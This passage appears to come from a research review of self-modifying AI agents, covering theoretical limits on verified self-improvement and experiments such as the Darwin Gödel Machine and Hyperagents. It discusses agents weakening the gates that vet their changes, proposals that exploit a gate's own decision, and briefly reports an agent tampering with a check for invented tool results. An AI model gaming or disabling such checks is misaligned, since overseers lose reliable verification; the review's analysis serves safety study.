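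Their example is a learner that separates two kinds of points with a polynomial and may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree $d$ can produce every possible labeling of any $d+1$ points on a line. Raising the degree never makes the fit to past data worse, so each step may look like an improvement. By degree 5,000, a learner with 1,000 examples could fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit would no longer be evidence that it had found a real pattern. The guarantee still holds if the degree is capped.

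If the guarantee is lost, no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible distribution, but a particular system may still do well on the data it receives. Wang and colleagues point out that large neural networks often generalize far better than worst-case theory predicts. Losing the guarantee also doesn't imply that the system has gained or will gain a new ability. Conversely, a learner that has only one rule keeps the guarantee even if that rule is useless. The theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, which may not hold for an agent whose actions partly determine its data.

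Finite capacity may not help much in practice either. Suppose an agent gives deterministic answers and its scaffold never exceeds one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Since a set of $N$ rules can produce every possible labeling of at most $\log_2 N$ points, the agent's capacity is at most 8 million. The guarantee still holds formally, but the agent would need many millions of test tasks before it became useful.

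Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard called Two-Gate. It accepts a change only if the new hypothesis class stays inside a family of fixed capacity $K$ and validation error falls by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ allows for measurement error and $\tau$ is a chosen margin. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

Under this rule, long runs require a lot of validation data. Measured error cannot fall below zero, so an agent that starts with an error of 0.8 can make 1,000 accepted changes only if $\varepsilon_V$ is at most 0.0004. With $n$ validation examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is roughly $\sqrt{K/n}$, so 1,000 changes would require about 6 million examples per unit of capacity $K$, ignoring constants. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest an unchangeable gate, outside enforcement or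 a second gate that protects the first, but they do not claim to have fully solved the resulting regress.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that if an agent's capacity outgrows the corrective feedback people can supply, it might treat each correction as an isolated exception and leave its general behaviour unchanged. They do not prove this claim. Losing a worst-case guarantee makes such an outcome possible but does not establish how likely it is.

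### Errors in testing

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that change their scaffold around a frozen model. Its main concern is that a change may fix some failed tasks but break others that used to succeed.

Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, $L$ the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in its overall expected reward, and $\delta$ the largest average change allowed on tasks that used to work. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, so

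$$\text{overall gain} \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)\,\delta.$$

If the agent fails 20 percent of its tasks, a modification with $L = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.04$ improves it by at least $0.05 - 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.018$. Cai and colleagues accept a modification only if this lower bound stays positive after allowing for measurement error.

The requirement creates a ceiling. With a total error allowance of $\varepsilon$, the rule can accept a change only while the agent's expected reward $J$ satisfies

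$$J < 1-(1-Z)\,\delta-\varepsilon.$$

If every task counts as either a success or a failure, then $J = 1-Z$. With $\delta = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the rule cannot accept any further changes once the agent solves about 91 percent of its tasks. With perfect measurement, the limit would rise to 96 percent.

This ceiling comes from the rule, so the agent may still be able to improve beyond it. Cai and colleagues give another rule, which measures how much each candidate loses on the old tasks instead of assuming the full $\delta$. They construct cases where this second rule can verify improvements above the first rule's ceiling.

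Verification still takes more test runs as the agent gets closer to a perfect score. If the agent is a distance $u$ below a perfect score, the number of runs that any reliable procedure needs grows at least in proportion to $1/u$ in the worst case. In the design that Cai and colleagues analyse, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly as $1/u^2$, so the total number of runs grows roughly as $1/u^4$. When the gap falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the minimum rises tenfold, but their design needs about 10,000 times as many runs.

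They also give an example of a system that stalled because of its tests. Using a frozen model and DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming problems, they generated 288 modifications by three methods. On separate tasks, between 26 and 39 percent of the modifications from each method appeared to meet a target for improvement, though the uncertainty was large. The acceptance rule, which had 48 validation tasks available in each setting, accepted only two. New test runs then gave evidence that one of the rejected modifications was a real improvement on the separate tasks. An observer who saw only the accepted versions could easily have concluded that the system could no longer produce improvements.

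Rules of this kind will also accept some harmful changes. If a rule has a 1 percent chance of accepting one in each round, the expected number accepted in 1,000 rounds is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, whether or not the rounds are independent. If they are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is over 99.99 percent.

Cai and colleagues deal with this by setting an error budget for the whole run. Keeping the chance of accepting a harmful change below 0.005 percent in each round keeps the chance of accepting any harmful change in 1,000 rounds below 5 percent. Under standard statistical bounds, this takes only about twice as many tests per round as a 1 percent risk does. So the accumulated errors seem manageable, at least while there is plenty of room to improve. Ten slightly harmful changes also need not ruin a run with hundreds of good ones.

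Here, though, a change is "harmful" only if it lowers the expected reward. A perfectly accurate rule will therefore accept a dangerous new ability that helps the agent with its tasks.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can be a perfect gate in general, one that always reaches a decision, accepts every improvement and rejects every other change. This is because a proposed change can depend on the gate's own decision. For example, a new version could run a copy of the gate on itself, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids accepting bad changes by giving up many good ones. Alternatively, limiting the evaluation and the number of proposals allows the gate to check every proposal, but it can then guarantee improvement only on the limited score.

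### Information from outside

Another argument for a ceiling is that a closed system cannot create information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a version for a model that trains on its own output. Let $X$ be the capability that the model is supposed to acquire and $P_t$ its parameters after round $t$. The mutual information $I(X;P_t)$ measures how much someone who knows $P_t$ thereby learns about $X$. In each round the model generates data and trains on it, with no other signal about $X$. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so

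$$I(X;P_{t+1}) \le I(X;P_t).$$

For example, if the model's training contains no information about a randomly chosen 20-digit password, no amount of self-training will reveal it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) calls such a system a "closed amplifier", which can at best rearrange what it already contains.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that a model gets no direction for improvement from imitating itself. If it learns to match its own output perfectly, it ends up where it started. With finite samples it may do worse, because rare outputs drop out by chance. In their simplest mathematical model, each round redraws $N$ samples from the last round's distribution and loses a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining diversity on average. With 1,000 samples per round, 37 percent of the diversity remains after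 1,000 rounds and less than 1 percent after 5,000. They stress that this describes plain resampling, not neural networks in general.

Most self-modifying systems are not closed in this sense. Zenil and colleagues note that a chess program can generate all of its own games, but the rules still determine who won. Proof checkers, test suites and experiments also expose mistakes, even those to which the model assigned a high probability of being correct. When a coding agent runs its code, the error message may give it information it did not already have.

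The outside correction can become rarer over time and still remove the original error, as long as it doesn't fade too fast. Suppose that in round $t$, starting from $t=0$, a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the new training distribution comes from the true distribution and the rest from the model. If $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)$, the error shrinks toward zero. If $\alpha_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, half of it remains forever. As with unbounded gains, the outcome depends on whether the sum of the terms is infinite, which it is in the first case but not in the second.

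Zenil and colleagues consider the evaluator a harder problem. A fixed test defines a limited task, so open-ended improvement would probably require better tests as well. If the system writes those tests itself, they may come to measure whether answers agree with the system's own judgments rather than whether they are correct.

The information argument also has a more basic weakness, which is that it limits how much information a system contains about something but not how much of that information the system can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so in the strict sense AlphaZero created no information, yet its games taught human players things they did not know.

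Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of $n$ positions, one of which holds a 1 while the rest hold 0. The full list contains $\log_2 n$ bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner that can inspect only $b$ positions obtains on average

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits. For $n = 1{,}024$, that is 0.7 bits after 64 positions and 5.5 bits after 512, out of 10. The list never changes, yet the learner knows more and more about it.

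This matters for catastrophic risk because some dangerous abilities consist mostly of working out consequences. A program's source code determines whether the program has a security flaw, so an agent with a copy of the code can find any flaw without further information if it has good enough methods and enough computing time. The information argument still rules out learning facts about the world that the system's data neither contain nor imply, such as how an untested chemical behaves.

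### What a search will find

An agent that can write and run Python can already express any computation at round 1, because Python is Turing-complete. A fixed program with access to the same model and tests could simulate the whole run, including every self-modification, so the run adds nothing to what the system could compute in principle. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites a related theorem and treats it as an upper limit, not as proof that capability cannot grow.

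Trying every possible string is too slow a way to find a given program. A string of 100 bits holds only about 12 characters of code, but there are about $10^{30}$ such strings, and checking a million of them per second would take about 40 quadrillion years. Language models do far better because they mostly propose code that makes sense, but this may also make them unlikely to propose a useful change that looks strange.

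Cai and colleagues define reachability as the probability that one attempt by the current agent produces a modification that meets a given standard. If that probability stays at 1 in 10,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 0.8 percent in 80 attempts and 39 percent in 5,000. A long run can therefore find modifications that short runs almost never find, even if the agent gets no better at searching. In that case, the original agent would do as well with the same number of attempts.

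In a real run, the probability also changes. A new debugging tool might raise it, and another change might lower it. Cai and colleagues construct a case where the first modification is a real improvement but leaves the agent no chance of producing another, so a system that kept only its latest version could not improve any further.

How much accumulation helps depends mostly on whether partial progress survives. Suppose an ability requires five changes, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any round. If each change helps enough for the system to keep it before looking for the next, the run needs about 5,000 rounds on average. If the changes are useless until all five are in place, and the system discards whatever doesn't help, all five must appear in the same round, which happens about once in $10^{15}$ rounds. An archive can help by keeping versions that have only some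 of the changes, though the system must still happen to branch from one of them.

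## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

An archive helps only if the system branches from the right version at the right time. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which several later systems build on, makes this choice with a short formula.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses and tests agents

Zhang and colleagues give each archived agent a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

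where $\alpha$ is the agent's benchmark score from 0 to 1 and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The system then picks parents at random in proportion to these weights. With three invented agents in the archive, the chances would be as follows.

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
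| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |

The best agent has about the same chance of being chosen as a parent as the worst because it has already had nine children. An agent's chance falls to zero only if it reaches a perfect score.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1 with a fixed prompt, decides what the chosen agent should change. It reads the agent's code, the log of a failed task and the hidden tests for that task, then describes one improvement as a feature request, which the agent implements. An agent can therefore get better at carrying out changes during a run, but the diagnosing model and its instructions stay the same from round 1 to round 80.

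The diagnosing model sees the hidden tests, so answers could have leaked into the agents. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of leaked answers. In a separate experiment, however, an agent tampered with a check for invented tool results.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Polyglot consists of 225 shorter exercises in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote all the modifications and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks. The weights of both models stayed fixed throughout.

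Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about \$350, so the system tests in stages. A new agent gets 10 tasks first, then 50 more if it can still edit code. Only an agent that solves over 40 percent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140. All of the first 60 tasks come from just two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, so agents are judged mostly on a rather narrow test.

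### What 80 rounds achieved

The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. It rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The final score is lower on the full benchmark, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on a small test.

Luck cannot explain most of the improvement, though. Among 80 equally good agents with a true success rate of 20 percent, the luckiest would score about 27 percent on 200 tasks, far below 50 percent. The result also seems repeatable on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Each repeat of the SWE-bench run would have cost about \$22,000.

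Zhang and colleagues also ran weakened versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row, where the meta agent is fixed, is the most informative about recursive self-improvement. That version still gains 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. A fixed meta agent that tries many ideas and keeps an archive can therefore produce more than half of the improvement without recursion.

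The remaining points may come from better agents writing better modifications. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent wrote every modification, so the improved agents probably broke their own code less often. But this also gave the full system about 41 working agents to choose from instead of 26, and its run cost more than twice as much as those of the weakened systems. Zhang and colleagues defend the expense by arguing that a method that keeps improving is better than a cheap one that stalls. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the weakened systems would have closed with a larger budget.

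The archive's contribution looks clearer. In the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but each later produced descendants that beat all earlier agents. A system that always branched from the best agent would not have built on either one. But one or both of the low scores may be measurement error, since an agent with a true success rate of 40 percent will often score at least 6 percentage points above or below that on 60 tasks. In that case, the archive would be keeping good agents that scored low by chance, as well as weaker agents that lead to better ones.

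### Edit tools and second attempts

The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single string. They learned to make several attempts at a task, use another model call to pick the best, and consider earlier attempts when making new ones. They also found better ways to manage long inputs.

These are all sensible improvements, but it's hard to call any of them a new kind of capability. The starting agent had a shell, and the description of its shell tool included a command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. The agent could also have used a shell command to replace a string. The description of the starting edit tool even included a note that it didn't support partial edits, which is close to a suggestion to add them.

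An agent can also score higher without gaining any ability if it makes several attempts at each task and a good judge picks which one to submit. This can bring its score much closer to its pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

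The best evidence for elicitation comes from an experiment run for another purpose. It tested whether the improvements depended on one model by putting different models into the starting agent and the best agent.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
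| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newer and stronger model, but in the starting scaffold it scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench, slightly below its predecessor's score. In the evolved scaffold it scored 59.5 percent. The run that evolved the scaffold never used this model or changed its weights, so the model must already have had most of the necessary skill, and the starting scaffold must have kept it from using that skill. An evaluator who tested the model only in the starting scaffold would have greatly underestimated its ability.

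Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, but on Polyglot the gains with other models are little more than one point. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its score to 32.0 percent, while 80 rounds of self-modification with o3-mini raised it to only 30.7 percent.

Agents also transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, against 20.0 for the starting agent. If that test had 200 tasks, like the comparison between models, the difference is nine tasks and could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues regard these as truly held-out tests. The results make it unlikely that the SWE-bench gains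 came from narrow tuning to that benchmark, but both benchmarks ask an agent to edit code, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

### Where the two benchmarks stand now

Newer models overtook these scores within months. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reported 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 88 percent on Polyglot. These figures come from different scaffolds, so they are not strictly comparable. For example, Polyglot's public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again, which Zhang and colleagues did not allow. Still, 88 percent leaves only about 27 of the 225 exercises unsolved, so Polyglot has little room left to distinguish good systems.

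In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's report on the audit, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

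The faulty tests affect at least 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16 percent of the benchmark. An agent that solved every task correctly might score only about 84 percent, so scores could level off while a run's agents were still improving. Zhang and colleagues had chosen this benchmark because people had filtered it to include only solvable tasks.

Earlier exposure to the problems matters less for comparisons within one experiment, because the starting agent and its descendants use the same model. But it strengthens the case that self-modification elicits capabilities the model already had. If the model has partly memorized the right fix, a better edit tool may just help it reproduce it.

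### An editable meta agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that better agents also write better modifications, which is much less plausible outside coding. An agent that got better at writing poems, for example, would not necessarily get better at changing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to deal with this. It puts the task agent, which does the actual work, and the meta agent, which makes the modifications, in a single program that the meta agent can edit. The meta agent can therefore also rewrite the procedure that will produce the next change. The evaluator, the tasks, the model and the number of rounds stay fixed, as does the rule for picking parents in the main experiments.

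The starting program is very simple. Its task agent sends the input to a model and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell and an edit tool, which already includes the string replacement that the original system had to develop. The program gives the meta agent the location of past results and the number of rounds left, but the starting prompt includes neither. The prompt is a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

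Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On Polyglot, 80 rounds brought a gain similar to the original system's, from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark. They then ran 100 rounds on two other tasks at once:

- In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The score is the share of correct predictions on 100 held-out papers.
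- In reward design, the agent writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements. A learning algorithm then trains the robot to get a high score. During the run the robot has to walk forward, but in the final test it has to raise its body as high as possible.

| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
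| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The last row shows the older system after the researchers rewrote its fixed diagnosis prompt for the new tasks. It did nearly as well as the newer system, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because with five pairs of runs, the test they used (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) can reach the usual 5 percent threshold only in its one-sided form, and only if all five pairs favour the same method. The results do support the claim that an editable meta agent can replace some prompt writing by people.

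### A zero that meant the wrong format

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, so the rise to 0.710 does not show that it learned to review papers from nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the formatting problem and describe part of the early improvement as learning the task's interface.

Most of the gain may well come from producing answers in the correct format. One of the evolved agents accepted 99 percent of papers and was correct on about 49 percent, so an agent that accepted every paper and formatted its answers correctly would score about 0.49. The remaining gain of roughly 22 points might reflect better judgement. A reviewer prompt written by people for an earlier project scored 0.630, within the 95 percent confidence interval for the evolved agents (0.590 to 0.750).

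The remaining gain seems to involve some learning about how to get judgements out of a model. Around round 39 of one run, the meta agent told the task agent to be rigorous and critical, which did not work reliably. By round 54 it had concluded that a language model needs a structured process more than an instruction about attitude. It then had the task agent list a paper's weaknesses against a checklist and apply explicit rules to reach a decision. Someone experienced in writing prompts would probably have tried this early, but the system found it from its own results.

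The format problem also affects the paper's most interesting experiment, which asks whether a meta agent gets better at making improvements in general. Zhang and colleagues define improvement@$k$ for a meta agent $M$ and a starting task agent $A$ as

$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*_k) - S(A),$$

where $S$ is the score on held-out tasks and $A^*_k$ is the best of up to $k$ task agents that $M$ produces, starting from $A$. They choose the best on separate validation tasks. $M$ itself stays fixed, so the measure reflects its skill at improving the task agent and not at improving itself.

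They took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a different job. The task agent now had to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems with 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. After 50 rounds, the results were:

| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the changes to the meta agent were generally useful, and that they mattered far more than anything the task agent had learned about papers or robots. The meta agents were not selected for grading mathematics, and few self-modification experiments even try to show improvement on a task that played no part in selection.

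But the task agent again started with a score of 0.0 because its output was in the wrong format. A meta agent that reads the failed results will soon notice this. The starting meta agent's prompt didn't mention where the results were, and in most runs that agent changed code for 50 rounds without fixing the format. So improvement@50 may largely measure whether a meta agent looks at the results before it changes anything. A cleaner experiment would start with a task agent that already answers in the right format.

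The transferred skill also looks less important in a longer run. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds with an editable meta agent, it reached 0.640 with the inherited agents and 0.610 from scratch, again without a statistically significant difference. The inherited changes sped up progress, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that they raised the final level, which matters more for a run of thousands of rounds.

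The system made a smaller but more convincing improvement when it started from a strong grader written by people, because that grader had no format problem to repair. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent, mostly because the new version recognized partly correct and almost correct solutions that the original had marked as simply right or wrong.

### Memory nobody asked for

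The meta agent produced the best candidates for an emergent capability in these experiments. In some runs, without being asked to keep records, it wrote a tool that logged every version's score and computed whether recent versions were improving. It also created a memory file for conclusions and plans.

According to the notes from one run, the version from round 55 judged 63 percent of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones, while the version from round 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. In round 66, accuracy fell to 52 percent because the agent had begun accepting nearly every paper. The meta agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection in round 65, and in its next change it added explicit reasons for rejection and a target of rejecting 55 to 65 percent of papers.

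The meta agent also learned to adjust its plans to the number of rounds left, planning large changes early and cautious ones near the end. It added a warning for when the task agent gave almost every paper the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues say these behaviours emerged without explicit instruction. They suggest that capable systems may develop such behaviours spontaneously once they can change their own code.

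Nobody requested the score trackers and note files, but the claim that the starting system lacked the ability to create them has weaker support. It could already write files, and it had access to all earlier agents and their results. Such features are common in ordinary software, so the model had almost certainly seen many examples in training. The changes to its code made the system regularly use abilities and information it already had.

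An experiment on the rule for picking parents supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the meta agent rewrite the rule. In every run, within a few rounds, the agent wrote a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus to the scores of options tried less often. Average test performance on papers and robots was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rules that the system wrote and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The method dates from 2002, so the model had probably learned it in training.

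Even a habit can matter for safety tests, though. The starting agent changed code more or less blindly, while the later agent kept notes on what had failed, used them to plan and took account of how much time it had left. This wasn't dangerous here, but an evaluator who checked the agent only at round 1 would have missed the change in behaviour, whether or not it counts as a new capability.

### The robot that jumped

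In reward design, when the goal was for a robot to raise its body, the evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that led it to jump, although the run had selected them only for getting the robot to walk. The hand-adapted version of the older system often got no further than rewards that led to standing. Rewarding height directly is an obvious approach, but it teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. A better reward makes it crouch and jump, even though crouching lowers its body at first.

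This ability is a better candidate for a new capability than the memory file in one respect, because it appeared on a task that wasn't used for selection. The score rose only slightly, from 0.348 to 0.372, but the behaviour was clearly different.

The run probably added something more ordinary than the jump itself. The starting agent's reward functions usually failed, either because they referred to variables that didn't exist in the simulator or because they produced no useful movement. In one run, the round 8 version added a list of valid variables and advice on reward design, which eliminated the failures from invented variables. Later versions added examples and typical ranges of values. From the start, the model may have contained the fact that jumping raises a body higher than standing does, and lacked only the documentation needed to turn it into working code.

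Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they describe as a long-term motivation for the work. In their experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

### High scores and good descendants

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, took a simpler approach shortly before the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their system always lets the best agent so far write the next version. "Best" depends on cost and speed as well as success:

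$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score, $c$ the cost per problem and $t$ the time. An agent that runs out of time loses half of its utility.

Over 15 rounds, the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 percent to a peak of 53 percent at round 14, after a drop from 44 percent at round 12 to 27 percent at round 13. With only 50 tasks, differences of several points could easily be noise, but the drop at round 13 looks too large for that. The agent soon built better editing tools. At round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27 to 47 percent in the same round. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems that depend less on navigating a large project, its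 score rose only from 65 to 71 percent.

A second run, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, produced little improvement. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scored 87 and 79 percent on the two tests, whereas the starting agent, built around o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged only 76 percent. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted a model that already reasoned well on its own.

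Gains from scaffolds were large where the model struggled with its tools and small where the problem was mostly one of reasoning. This fits elicitation of existing abilities better than the growth of new ones, although a test on which the model already scores about 80 percent leaves little room for gains of either kind.

Selecting the highest scorer also assumes that agents that code well will produce descendants that code well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support for this assumption. The measures that the two earlier systems used to choose parents correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants performed in the long run.

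Their alternative judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The system adds up the tests that the clade's members have passed and failed, and estimates the agent's promise as

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in the clade of } a}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}.$$

Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, and its three children pass 12, 15 and 15. Agent B passes 21, and its children pass 30, 33 and 36. A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has passed 72 of 240 tests, or 30 percent, while B's has passed 120, or 50 percent. The system favours B because it compares clades rather than individual scores, which would favour A. To avoid relying too much on small samples, it draws a random plausible value for each agent from its clade's record and branches from the agent with the highest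 draw.

The new estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-term success on the two benchmarks. The system also separates testing from modification, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first few tasks. Its best agent scored 56.67 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50 and 53.33 percent for the two earlier methods. The gap is small, but the new method also used less than half as much computing time as a competing method. The comparison is imperfect because the Self-Improving Coding Agent hit repeated errors after using 45 percent of its budget.

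Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew the true expected quality of the best agent that each clade would eventually produce. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses one unit of it.

The practical system has data only on descendants that already exist. It can identify a mediocre ancestor with good descendants, but not a line whose first useful result is still a thousand rounds away. In a very long run, it might therefore pass over the lines that would lead to a late jump, though its random draws give them some chance.

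Its best agent, which the system had optimized on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, also did well under other conditions. When it used the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, it matched the best officially checked agents designed by people. This is an impressive engineering result, but matching human designs with the same kind of model doesn't indicate a new kind of ability.

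Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine include *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), by Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, in which agents learn from one another's experience, and *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), in which agents modify themselves while they work on a task. According to *Hyperagents*, such successors still work mainly on coding and rely on an improvement procedure that people wrote and the agents cannot change.

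### The five tests applied

None of these systems passes all five tests for an emergent capability, mostly because the researchers aimed to raise scores and did not run the comparisons the tests require.

| Test | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Self-Improving Coding Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting system lacks the ability | Unlikely, since its shell could already do most of what the new tools do | Unknown for jumping, unlikely for memory | Unknown |
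| The ability appears on other kinds of task | Partly, but only within coding | Yes, for jumping and for the meta agent's skill | Unknown |
| The gain is not a format repair | Probably passes, though better editing tools account for part of it | Fails for much of the gain on papers and mathematics | Same as the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| A chain of changes produced it | Plausible, given the long line of descent | Plausible, since later changes used earlier notes | Plausible |
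| The starting system cannot match it at equal cost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine would get much the same entries as the Darwin Gödel Machine because it searches for the same kind of agent, only more efficiently.

Anyone who can pay for a self-modification run could also afford the missing comparison, which would spend the same amount on repeated attempts by the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench cost \$22,000. At \$350 for 60 tasks, that would buy about 63 attempts at each task. If the starting agent had a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would have a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once. Researchers could then list the tasks that the evolved agent solves and the starting agent never does. A long list would be the first real evidence that self-modification had extended what the model could do.

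For the jumping robot, researchers could give the starting agent the simulator's list of valid variables and ask it to write several hundred reward functions. If some of them made the robot jump, the run had supplied little more than documentation. If none did, researchers could remove the accumulated advice on reward design piece by piece to see which parts the jump depends on.

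## Studies of whether gains continue over many rounds

Improvement in *Hyperagents* levelled off within a few hundred rounds. In most other systems that researchers have tracked round by round, the gains shrank much sooner, often after the first few changes. A few runs stopped improving and then started again, and these are more useful for guessing what might happen over thousands of rounds.

### Large first steps

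In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading language models to improve a smaller agent. Each model had 24 hours and four graphics processors, and it could rewrite the small agent's scaffold, retrain its weights, or both. The small agent began as a 9-billion-parameter model without instruction training, inside a minimal scaffold. Its tasks came from five benchmarks covering software repair, terminal commands, everyday apps, telecom customer service, and tool use with memory. During a run, the improving model could score candidate versions of the agent on a selection set without seeing the tasks in it. At the end it submitted one version, which the researchers tested on separate tasks.

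Each model made three attempts per benchmark, for a total of 75 runs. The small agent's weighted average score started at about 1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 24 percent, and the other three models to between 8 and 12 percent. A reference agent, which used the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model and a better scaffold, scored 37 percent.

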